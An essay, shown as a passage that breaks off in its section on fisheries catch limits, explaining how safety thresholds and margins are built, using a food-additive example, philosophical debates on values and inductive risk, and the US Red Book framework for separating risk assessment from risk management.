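# Who should set safety margins: whether expert reviewers should judge thresholds or only the evidence behind them

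## What a safety margin is made of

A safety threshold is the level at which an activity becomes forbidden or an action becomes required. It may be a dose of a chemical, a load on a crane, a season's catch of fish, or an AI system's ability to help with a dangerous task. Thresholds are usually set well short of the point at which the evidence indicates harm, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. Whoever sets a threshold needs technical knowledge to work out where harm begins, and must also decide how much risk other people should live with. Governments, companies and international bodies therefore ask experts to review thresholds, but there is no general agreement on how far a review should go. A panel might check only the data, or it might also judge whether the margin is wide enough, or whether the threshold as a whole is too strict or too lax.

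Food safety offers the plainest example, because the arithmetic takes one line and toxicologists have used it since the 1950s.

### The hundredfold example

Suppose a laboratory feeds a new food additive to rats every day for most of their lives. At 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the rats look no different from rats that ate none of it. At the next dose tested, 150 mg/kg, their livers show damage. Toxicologists call the 50 mg/kg dose the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food*, a handbook from the United Nations' food and health agencies (FAO and WHO), defines it as the largest amount that causes no adverse change distinguishable from those seen in untreated animals. Toxicologists then divide the NOAEL by 100 to get the permitted human dose, 0.5 mg/kg a day, or 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

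The threshold here is 0.5 mg/kg. The evidence indicates harm at 150 mg/kg but does not show what happens between 50 and 150. Toxicologists measure the safety margin from the highest dose at which they saw no harm, here 50 mg/kg, so they would call it a factor of 100.

The word "threshold" can mislead because toxicologists often use it for a biological fact, the dose below which a body does not react, while regulators use it for a rule. The FAO/WHO glossary also uses "margin of safety" only for the gap between the permitted dose and what people actually take in. If consumers of the additive average 0.1 mg/kg a day, their margin in that narrower sense is fivefold, regardless of the results in rats.

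Three different things went into the 0.5: a measurement, an allowance for what nobody knows, and a choice of how much risk to accept.

The measurement, 50 mg, is the most solid of the ingredients, but it is less certain than it looks. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) point out in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* that a NOAEL is not a dose with zero effect. It depends on how many animals the laboratory used, how it spaced the doses and how sensitive its tests were, and in some cases it has coincided with effects as large as 25%. If the additive damages the liver of one rat in twenty at 50 mg, and the laboratory gave that dose to twenty rats, there is a 36% chance that none of them would be harmed. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs and more permissive limits, when poor evidence should lead to stricter ones.

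The uncertainty allowance is the part of the margin that covers what the evidence leaves unknown. By convention, toxicologists allow a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another factor of ten for differences among people, which gives the 100. The number is a default, used when nobody has better data on the chemical, and *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty*, a 2023 paper on genes and environment, calls the division a "relatively rigid and formalized procedure". EFSA (2026), the European Union's food safety authority, has been revising its guidance on such factors. *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), a British discussion paper on the draft that does not represent the views of the committee that received it, reports that EFSA's scientists propose to keep the 100 and recommend that an international expert group evaluate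 the science behind it.

The remaining component is the level of protection, which is how much risk the decision-maker will accept, stated as a goal. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, the trade treaty that covers food safety rules, lets each member government set the level it considers appropriate, and notes that many governments call this the "acceptable level of risk".

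The 0.5 also depends on this choice, though that is harder to see because the division by 100 looks like purely an allowance for ignorance. The factor of ten for differences among people protects somebody ten times as sensitive as the typical person. A few people may be more sensitive still, and someone has to decide how many of them the limit may leave unprotected. Even if toxicologists knew exactly how sensitivity varied across the population, someone would still have to decide what share to protect. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* gives 95, 99 or 99.99% as possible choices, each of which would lead to a different permitted dose from the same rat study.

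Nobody writes the stopping point down in ordinary practice. The FAO and WHO define an acceptable daily intake, the official name for a figure like the 0.5, as an amount that a person can take in every day for life "without appreciable health risk". Martin and colleagues report that no one has ever given "appreciable" a binding number. They infer from later guidance that most specialists have in mind a risk between one extra case in 100,000 people and one in a million, and add that it is impossible to tell whether limits derived with the usual factors keep the risk that low.

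Some newer calculations state the choice explicitly. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a 2026 paper on the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, includes one done in a spreadsheet, with the inputs in separate rows. One row holds a dose estimated from animal data, 0.20 mg/kg a day. Others hold ranges for uncertain quantities, including a factor between about 2 and 42 for differences among people. Another holds a "population incidence goal" of 1%, with the note "user target". The result is 0.0005 mg/kg a day, half of what the paper's conventional division gives. A better study could correct the animal data and the ranges, but not the 1%, which the analyst chose. On its face, that goal is a thousand times looser than one in 100,000, and toxicology alone cannot settle which of the two is right.

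This is also why "conservative" causes so much trouble in arguments about margins. The International Programme on Chemical Safety's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) distinguishes being conservative about protection goals from being conservative about uncertainty. A toxicologist who calls 0.5 mg conservative might mean that the goal is strict, or that the true dose meeting an ordinary goal is probably higher than 0.5 mg. Someone who wants to relax the limit needs to know which, because data could settle the second claim but the first is a matter of values.

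A precautionary threshold is stricter than established harm requires, because decision-makers set it to guard against harm that is possible but unproven. For example, cells in a dish might react to the additive at very low concentrations, hinting at a hormonal effect that no animal study has yet confirmed or excluded. A regulator might then cut the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 while research continues. The WTO agreement permits such provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient, provided the government seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The FAO/WHO handbook describes a milder version, the temporary acceptable daily intake, for which experts apply a larger factor than normal and set an expiry date because the data cover short-term use but not a lifetime. The line between precaution and ordinary practice is blurred, since the factor of 100 is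 already a form of caution. Roughly, the usual factor protects untested people from a known effect, while the cut to 0.05 guards against an effect that nobody has yet shown in a living animal.

### Who supplies each part, and who answers for it

On paper, the division of labour is clear. The laboratory supplies the measurement, and experts judge it and supply the uncertainty allowance. The FAO/WHO glossary describes the safety factor as something risk assessment experts apply, and lists "acceptable risk" as a management term. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that adopts international food standards, divides its own work this way. Under its *Draft Risk Analysis Principles* for additives, a scientific committee assesses safety, a second committee recommends what to do, and the Commission adopts the result. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) call for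 a "functional separation" between risk assessors and risk managers, and make the managers responsible for resolving how uncertainty affects the decision.

Practice is messier, as Codex more or less admits. The same *Working Principles* tell managers to set a "risk assessment policy" before the experts begin, in consultation with the experts and other interested parties. FAO's *General principles of food safety risk management* say this policy guides the value judgements and policy choices that experts meet during the assessment. Where this guidance is missing, as with the unquantified "appreciable risk", the experts who divide by 100 also end up choosing the level of protection, or inherit one from the toxicologists who settled on the factor decades ago.

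Here, a reviewer is an expert or panel independent of the people whose work they examine. Reviewers of the additive know how such studies go wrong, what liver damage in a rat tends to mean for a person, and which questions the researchers failed to ask. They are accountable for the accuracy of their judgement and for being candid about its limits.

The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to set the threshold, perhaps a minister, an agency head or a company's board, and must answer for it to voters, courts or owners. Decision-makers ought to know what the additive is for, what could replace it, what a lower limit would cost and whether inspectors could enforce it. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) argues in an appendix that a scientist facing uncertainty does well to reserve judgement, but a risk manager who does the same has in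 effect chosen the status quo. If the additive is already on sale, people go on eating it while the decision is put off.

The people who eat the product know things that are not in the file, such as how much of it their children really eat and whether they would miss it if shops stopped selling it. They answer to nobody for the threshold, but they live with its consequences. A parent and a shareholder in the manufacturer may view a risk of one in 100,000 quite differently without either being wrong about toxicology. They may also disagree about whom to protect. A single safe dose makes that question easy to avoid, but *Translational toxicology and exposomics for food safety risk management* points out that once assessors report a range instead, managers have to say whether they mean to protect the most sensitive individuals or the bulk of the population.

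### What a reviewer could say about the 0.5

A reviewer's remit is the set of instructions that defines what the reviewer may judge. There are three main kinds, each broader than the last.

An evidence review judges only whether the data and analysis support the claims made. For the additive, the reviewer could say that the rat study was sound and reasonably supports a NOAEL of 50 mg. Or the reviewer might find that the laboratory overlooked early liver changes at 50, so that the true NOAEL is the next dose down, say 15, and the same division gives 0.15. If the manufacturer's file claims that people are at most ten times as sensitive as rats, the reviewer may test that too, because it is a statement of fact. The reviewer does not judge whether 0.5 leaves a large enough margin.

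Reviewers of a margin also judge whether it follows from the evidence and the stated level of protection. Suppose the minister's goal is that no more than one consumer in 100,000 should suffer liver damage from the additive. The reviewers take that goal as given and ask whether dividing by 100 meets it. They might find that some people clear this chemical from the body so slowly that 0.5 is too high and 0.1 would fit the goal better. Or they might find new human data showing that people are less sensitive than rats, so that 0.5 is stricter than the minister asked for. They can reach either finding even if they disagree with the goal.

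Margin reviews have two practical weaknesses. First, they need a stated goal, and "without appreciable risk" is too vague to use in a calculation. A reviewer given only that phrase should report that nobody can check the margin until someone specifies its goal. Second, the calculation may be very rough. Martin and colleagues warn that different methods of estimating the dose for so small a risk can disagree by several orders of magnitude, so a reviewer may only be able to say that 0.5 falls within a wide range.

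A threshold review also judges whether the level of protection itself is right. The reviewer could say that a risk limit of one in 100,000 is too lax for a dye used only to brighten sweets, or needlessly strict for a preservative that prevents food poisoning. Either judgment might be sensible, but long experience with animal studies gives nobody special authority to make it, and a panel of toxicologists may not be typical of the people who will eat the sweets. The case for letting experts comment on the level of protection is stronger when they stick to comparisons. A reviewer who has seen many files might notice that the same ministry accepts only a tenth of the risk from a similar dye, and FAO asks managers to avoid such arbitrary differences.

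Philosophers of science dispute whether even an evidence review can be free of such choices. One practical danger is that experts impose their own tolerance for risk. A toxicologist who thinks that no dye is worth any risk to a child may divide by 1,000 instead of 100 and call the whole 1,000 a safety factor. The minister then receives a figure of 0.05 and takes it for a scientific finding. An expert who thinks the public worries too much could just as quietly raise the figure. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in the United States, some risk assessments contain hidden policy choices that science "can inform but not determine", and these distort official estimates of what a regulation is worth.

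The opposite danger is that a decision-maker presents a choice as science. A minister who wants the additive on sale announces that experts have shown 0.5 mg to be safe, without saying that "safe" depends on a level of risk someone chose. Consumers who would have accepted less risk are told they have misunderstood the toxicology. If people later fall ill, the minister can blame the panel, even though its members may have checked only a rat study.

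## Separating the evidence from the choice of acceptable risk

Limiting a panel to reviewing evidence assumes that it can judge data without also judging how much risk people should bear. If that assumption is false, a minister who asks toxicologists to assess only a rat study will also get some of their ethical judgments, however carefully the ministry words the request. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the late 1940s without settling it, but they have identified fairly precisely where value judgments enter a technical finding, which anyone commissioning a review needs to know.

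### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside the usual reasons for thinking that science involves values. Scientists choose their topics partly on moral grounds, and they have prejudices like anyone else. Defenders of value-free science had answers to both points: the choice of topic comes before the science starts, and good method exists to reduce prejudice. Rudner wanted to find values inside the method itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

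1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. **Thus:** scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An inspector might test samples of both in the same way, but most of us would demand far more confidence about the drug. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they set off the first atomic bomb. He wanted to know why they thought that probability was high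 enough, and whether anybody had put the question in those terms.

The risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It is easiest to see in a significance test. A toxicologist who compares dosed rats with undosed ones will usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. If the toxicologist moves from 5% to 1%, the same study design will produce fewer false alarms but miss more real harms, and the toxicologist can't determine from the rat data which error is worse.

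Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny. Most later debate has been about step 1, which Rudner considered obvious, and about whether judging the ethical seriousness in step 4 is part of a scientist's job.

### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He suggested that their job is to say how probable each hypothesis is on the available evidence and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

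In his example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine, finds no active virus, and considers whether to accept the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. That hypothesis does not specify who will get the injections. A doctor about to inoculate children needs more confidence than a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys, so a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" cannot serve both. Adopting the strictest user's standard does not help, because it will be wrong for everybody with less at stake. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard to it.

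This is the ideal version of an evidence review, but Jeffrey acknowledged its problems. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it would be hard to carry out even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation.

Rudner anticipated this move in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is, say, 4% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 4%. Accepting that hypothesis could also be a mistake that harms people, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment, only at an earlier step. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He conceded that the objection was among the weightiest against his view, and that the difficulties might be fatal to it, but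 thought they did not make Rudner's first premise any more defensible.

Jeffrey's reply seems right for a person thinking alone. Someone can be 4% confident of rain without first accepting a proposition about their own confidence. The reply is less convincing for a panel, which has to publish something. If its report gives 4%, the members have decided that their analysis was good enough to publish that figure instead of "between 1% and 15%" or "we don't know", knowing that people will act on it. The philosopher Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on similar grounds in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete his argument, and holds that, for deep-seated practical reasons, science advisers have to make value judgments.

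A panel that reports a risk estimate instead of a safety verdict still makes value judgments, but those judgments may matter less. Choosing between reporting a risk of 4% and 5% influences the outcome much less than choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", though how much less depends on how the decision-maker uses the number.

### The expected-cost rule

Jeffrey uses the standard rule for rational choice under uncertainty, which he calls the Bayes criterion. The decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the best total. For a simple safety decision, this reduces to a one-line formula.

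Suppose a minister must either restrict a food additive or leave it on sale. Let *p* be the probability that it does harm at the amounts people now eat. Let *F* be what society loses if the minister restricts a harmless additive. Let *M* be how much worse off society is if the minister leaves a harmful additive on sale instead of restricting it.

Restricting is a mistake only if the additive is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it on sale is a mistake only if the additive is harmful, so that costs *pM* on average. The minister should restrict when

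*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Now suppose that the panel reports a 4% probability of harm, and that two ministers disagree about how bad a missed harm would be.

| Cost of a missed harm | Cut-off | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of leaving on sale | Decision at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 99*F* | 1% | 0.96*F* | 3.96*F* | Restrict |
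| *M* = 9*F* | 10% | 0.96*F* | 0.36*F* | Leave on sale |

The ministers have the same evidence and have made no arithmetic errors. Another rat study could change the 4% figure, but it could not establish whether a missed harm is 9 or 99 times as bad as a needless restriction.

The formula can also be used to infer how a panel weighs the two errors. At a 4% probability of harm, the expected losses are equal when *M* is 24 times *F*. If a panel reports 4% and adds that the additive should be restricted, it implies that a missed harm is more than 24 times as bad as a needless restriction, even if no member considered that ratio. Reporting only the 4% would leave the choice open. The same reasoning applies in criminal law. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

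The rule oversimplifies most real decisions. It assumes that a restriction removes the harm completely and that the minister has only two options, when it is often possible to print a warning or wait for another study. It measures illness and lost sales on one scale and adds them together, even though consumers bear the illness and manufacturers bear much of the lost sales. It also requires a single probability, which a panel may be unable to give.

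Suppose the panel can say only that the probability lies between 2% and 20%. The minister with a 1% cut-off can ignore the uncertainty, because every value in the range is high enough to justify a restriction. The minister with a 10% cut-off can't, because the cut-off falls inside the range. One response is to act as though the worst case were true. Jeffrey discusses a rule of this kind, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum risk. Jeffrey thought it extremely pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but complained that there was no account of when. Deciding when to be that cautious is a choice about attitudes to risk, so it belongs with the minister. If the panel reports 20% because it prefers to be careful, and doesn't say so, it makes that choice for the minister.

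### Fixed standards of proof

Many panels never give a probability. They report that a study "shows no adverse effect at 50 mg", and so accept a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. Isaac Levi discusses whether scientists can do this and stay value-neutral in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960. As he describes the dispute, Rudner's side gives up neutrality because scientists accept hypotheses, and Jeffrey's side preserves it by denying that they do. Levi argues that scientists can accept hypotheses and remain neutral, provided that they use scientific standards of proof, which reflect the aims of inquiry. On this view a toxicologist applies the profession's standard, as a juror applies the court's, without adjusting it to a personal view of the stakes.

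The philosopher Stephen John has supported fixed, demanding standards for a more practical reason, at least when scientists address the general public. That audience includes both the doctor and the vet. If each scientist set the standard according to their own sense of the stakes, nobody could interpret "we found no effect" without knowing that scientist's ethics. With a shared standard, readers know what a finding means and can make their own allowance for it.

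That is a good reason for consistency, but it does not make the chosen threshold neutral. Somebody has chosen a balance between false alarms and missed harms, and a balance that keeps errors out of textbooks may suit a regulator badly. Suppose a chemical gives liver tumours to one rat in ten, and undosed rats never get them. A laboratory compares 50 dosed rats with 50 undosed ones, using a standard two-sided exact test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty. The difference is significant only if at least six dosed rats develop tumours, so the test will miss this harm about 62% of the time. A minister who takes "no significant effect" to mean "probably safe" has unknowingly accepted that balance.

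The panel can fix this fairly easily by reporting the estimated effect and the range of effects the study could not rule out, and letting the minister decide how to treat them. But the significance test comes after many other judgments, some of which are much harder to leave to the minister.

### Value choices inside the data

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify what they observe and interpret the results. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed rats 1, 10 or 100 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day for two years, with about 50 female rats at each dose, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study when setting limits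 for dioxin in the environment.

Pathologists have read those slides at least three times. The Dow team read them first, and Robert Squire reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 the paper industry, whose mills were a source of dioxin, had a contractor assemble seven pathologists, who used a new classification system meant to make such readings clearer. The three readings gave different tumour counts from the same pieces of liver. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a "consensus". Their count led Maine to relax its regulation.

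Even pathologists acting in good faith have to decide how to classify borderline growths. A pathologist who calls them all harmless will rarely report a tumour that isn't there but will miss some real ones, which makes dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all malignant leads to the opposite errors, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences ought to weigh them.

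Douglas supports blinding in general but explains that hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully ensure that any leaning affected dosed and undosed rats alike. The two higher doses poisoned the liver in ways that any pathologist would recognise under the microscope, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups. The pathologists could therefore tell which slides came from heavily dosed animals, and which way an error would push the result.

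The next choice was how to interpret the counts. On all three readings, rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. One interpretation is that dioxin has a biological threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. Eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose also showed signs of poisoning, which supports this interpretation because the tumours may have resulted from damage that only larger doses cause. The other interpretation is that the study was too small to detect an excess at the lowest dose. If that dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would still have a 60% chance of including no extra cases. Douglas considers both interpretations plausible. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries such as the United States, which assumed that the risk shrinks steadily with the dose and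 never quite reaches zero.

Douglas and Jeffrey disagree about who can weigh these errors. Jeffrey would leave it to the user. Douglas answers that users cannot weigh a risk they have never heard of; a minister who receives a table of tumour counts, for example, does not know how many were borderline. She says that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it. She adds that scientists need not consider the social consequences where there is almost no uncertainty, or where an error would affect nobody outside the laboratory.

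The additive from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Early liver damage at 50 mg/kg would lower its limit from 0.5 to 0.15 mg/kg. Suppose three livers at that dose were borderline and the pathologist recorded them as normal. That decision would have more than tripled the limit, and the minister would have received it as part of the measurement.

### Hedging until the finding is safe

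Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) is probably the best reply to Douglas. Betz accepts that scientists who must choose between plain claims under uncertainty, such as "dioxin has a threshold" and "dioxin has no threshold", cannot avoid arbitrary choices with serious consequences, but he denies that they must choose. They can report a range of tumour counts, run the analysis under both models and vary the significance level, then publish all the results. If even that is too ambitious, they can say that an outcome is possible, or that they have been unable to rule it out.

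Douglas anticipated this sort of answer in later work, which Betz quotes. She argued that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and the scientist still has to judge that it is accurate enough, which is Rudner's regress again. Betz replies that the regress stops because a scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the facts that everyone already takes for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. These could be wrong in principle, but nobody thinks that a minister must weigh the moral consequences of error before relying on them. Betz adds that a full confession of ignorance is itself well supported, because otherwise it would not be a full confession.

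Betz points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, whose guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists barely understand the process and should say so. In the higher states, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a likelihood, and finally a full probability distribution. Authors who cannot defend one kind of statement should use a weaker one. Betz favors this approach because he thinks elected institutions, not "a handful of experts", should determine collective goals.

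Critics have attacked both the example and the general claim. Stephen John argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC has to "translate" claims, and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that scientific inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. They were answering a different author, who had rejected the argument from inductive risk as it applies to risk assessment, but their point is also relevant to Betz's claim.

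Deciding how much to hedge involves a choice about acceptable risk. A panel can avoid error by saying that dioxin may or may not cause cancer at low doses, but that is nearly useless to a minister. Any more useful statement carries some chance of error, and how much the panel should accept depends partly on how much the minister needs an answer and how bad a wrong one would be. Reporting the result of every possible analysis doesn't avoid the need for judgment either. Three readings of the slides, two models and three significance levels give 18 results, and ten independent two-way choices would give 1,024, too many for a minister to read. Someone must select a few to print, and a panel could steer the decision through that selection without making a false statement.

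Betz replies that a shortage of time or skill does not discredit value-free science as an ideal that scientists should try to approach. Some later defenders go further and argue that pursuing it is worthwhile even if attaining it would be undesirable. Even if they are right, a reviewer with a deadline needs to know what to do about the part of the ideal that is out of reach. On that question, Betz and Douglas disagree less than they seem to. Betz has shown that scientists could leave many of the choices Douglas assigns to them to the minister, by presenting alternatives, but as Douglas has shown, they must first notice that they are making choices.

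### Questions that science cannot answer

Sometimes a panel cannot narrow the range at all. In 1972, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. He argued that when public policy depends on such questions, scientists must play a different role than they do when science has a clear answer.

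Suppose the minister in the additive example will accept one case of liver damage in 100,000 people and asks whether 0.5 mg/kg meets that goal. To make the task easier, suppose also that rats and people are equally sensitive and that untreated rats never develop the damage. A laboratory would need about 300,000 rats to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at that level of risk. Douglas cites a 1996 figure of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats, or $15,000 per rat. At that price the experiment would cost $4.5 billion. In reality some untreated rats do develop the damage, so the laboratory would need many more animals to detect the extra cases, and it would still have to infer the risk to people from the results in rats.

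*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva*, accepted Weinberg's idea but objected that his examples mixed questions that scientific methods inherently cannot answer with questions that are unanswerable only because of what scientists do not yet know. The difference matters to a minister deciding whether to wait for more research. There is no point in waiting for the experiment with 300,000 rats, because nobody will ever run it. But toxicologists might discover how dioxin promotes tumours, which would show whether low doses can promote them without anyone having to count rare cancers. A reviewer who calls for more research should therefore specify what research is needed and whether it could plausibly change the answer.

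The acceptable level of risk is not a trans-scientific question in Weinberg's sense, because it is not a question of fact. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the evidence doesn't settle the answer, and an expert may feel obliged to give a number anyway. Experts' training helps with trans-scientific questions because they can rule out answers that conflict with what is known and explain which of the rest they find more plausible, though they should label that as judgment. Their training gives them no such advantage in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

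### What reviewers can hand over and what they must disclose

Reviewers can leave a judgment to the decision-maker whenever they can describe the alternatives and show what follows from each. The clearest case is how to weigh a missed harm against a needless restriction, because reviewers don't need to consider this at all. They can also leave open the choice between a threshold and a no-threshold model by presenting both results and the arguments for each. They can leave the significance level to the decision-maker if they report the size of the effect and its uncertainty instead of whether it is significant. The decision-maker may still ask which model the reviewers find more credible. That is a fair question about evidence, and they can answer it without saying which error they would rather make.

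Other judgments have to stay with the reviewers because nobody else can make them. A minister cannot classify a growth under a microscope or tell from a laboratory's records whether its technicians were careless. A minister also cannot decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to include in a report, since that takes knowledge of what the report leaves out. Someone must still make these judgments when one office assesses risk and another manages it, and the separation only settles which office does.

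Reviewers should disclose these judgments to the decision-maker. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments in their work, and warned against making them "unconsciously, haphazardly", though he is sometimes read as permitting scientists to follow their consciences. For the three doubtful livers, a useful disclosure would take two sentences: "We classed three borderline livers as normal. Had we classed them as damaged, the same method would have given a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.5." Readers could see from this what the pathologists did and how much it raised the limit, which they could not see from a general statement that "expert judgment was applied".

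No panel can disclose everything, but the expected-cost rule can help it choose what to disclose. If reasonable readings of the slides put the probability of harm anywhere from 3% to 6%, a minister with a cut-off of 1% or 10% would make the same decision whichever reading the panel used. With a cut-off of 5%, the decision would depend on the reading, so the minister would need to know about the borderline growths. Reviewers should therefore give priority to disclosing the choices that could move the estimate across the cut-off. If they don't know the cut-off, they can report the range and show at which cut-offs within it each choice would matter.

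People are also bad at recognizing their own leanings, so even honest disclosure will miss some of them. When a lot depends on a classification, the panel can have one pathologist count every borderline growth as a tumour and another count none. The difference between the two totals shows how much the judgment matters, even if neither pathologist could explain how they usually classify such growths.

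Value judgments affect even how pathologists read slides, but that is not a reason for the panel to set the acceptable risk too. A pathologist has to class a doubtful growth one way or the other to finish the job, but doesn't have to decide whether a missed harm is 9 or 99 times as bad as a needless restriction.

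## Writing the reviewers' remit

A remit needs to specify which quantities the reviewers set, which they only check, whether the decision-maker may overrule their figure, and who may grant exceptions. If it is vague on any of these, the panel and the minister will have to settle the question later, probably during a dispute. American fisheries councils, European food regulators and NASA have made these choices in very different ways, and all three arrangements have been in use long enough for their weaknesses to become clear.

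### The Red Book and its corrections

During the 1970s, US agencies regulated more and more chemicals, often on meager and indirect evidence, and their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde caused bitter disputes. Congress wanted to know whether the science would be more reliable if someone other than the regulators did it. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, answered that question.

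The committee behind it defined risk assessment as using facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health, and risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them. A full assessment has four steps. For the food additive in the earlier sections, assessors would establish whether it damages the liver, how the damage grows with the dose, how much of the additive people eat, and how large and how uncertain the resulting risk is.

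The Red Book committee found that scientific assessments involve policy choices, though people often cite the book for a clean split between science and policy. At many points in an assessment, data are missing and the assessor has to choose a method for doing without them, such as a formula for inferring the effect of small doses from that of large ones. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy", the term Codex also uses, and wanted agencies to write them down in advance, with a default for each gap in the data. An assessor could depart from a default if evidence about the particular chemical justified it, and outside scientists would check the justification. Reviewers can judge whether an assessor properly applied the customary factor of ten between rats and people, or had good grounds for dropping it, without judging whether ten was a wise choice.

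The committee also sketched a remit for an independent panel, which would review an agency's written assessment before the agency took, or decided against, any major action. The panel would check the assessment for completeness, scientific accuracy and consistency with the guidelines. It could see all the agency's data, but no information about the costs or politics of regulating. Agency employees could not serve on it, and neither could anyone whose employer had a substantial interest in the substance under review. The panel's verdict would not bind the agency, because officials who must justify an action need to keep authority over it. But they would have to discuss any important criticism, and a court might later examine their reply.

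An industry group and a bill in Congress both proposed to go further and take risk assessment out of the agencies altogether. The National Research Council committee surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staffs kept policy concerns out of the science. It also thought separation would do harm, because assessors need to know which measures a regulator is considering to estimate exposure under each one, and the regulator needs to hear directly from them how uncertain the estimates are. The committee therefore asked agencies to distinguish assessment from management in writing, but did not ask them to reorganize.

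Ten years later Warner North, who had served on the committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the description of the elements of assessment and management was perhaps the most widely reproduced part of the committee's report. But a panel can carry out all four steps perfectly and still answer a question nobody needed answered, a problem the description leaves out. Two later Council reports tried to fix this. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people affected by a decision should help to frame the questions from the start, and that analysis and discussion should inform each other throughout. *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that assessors begin with the options open to the decision-maker and then work out which analysis would help to choose among them. It also recommended estimating the actual risk at a given dose for illnesses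 other than cancer, for which toxicologists had usually supplied only a dose presumed to be safe.

Both reports kept the distinction between assessment and management but changed the question put to reviewers. Under the 1983 scheme, a minister might ask a panel whether 0.5 mg/kg of the additive is safe. After 2009, it is better to ask how many people would fall ill at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 mg/kg, and how far a warning label would reduce that number.

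### Fisheries: one number each

US fisheries managers have divided a safety margin into two numbers and given the scientists one and the politicians the other. Eight regional councils manage fishing in federal waters, and each has a scientific and statistical committee. The scientists estimate the overfishing limit, *L*, the largest catch a stock can sustain that year. They also estimate σ (sigma), which measures how far off *L* might be. The council chooses *P*\*, the probability of overfishing that it is prepared to accept. The acceptable biological catch, or ABC, is then

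*ABC* = *L* · exp(*σ* · *z*(*P*\*))

Here *z*(*P*\*) is the standard normal quantile, the point on a bell curve with a share *P*\* of the area to its left. It is negative when *P*\* is below 0.5, so the permitted catch is below *L*.

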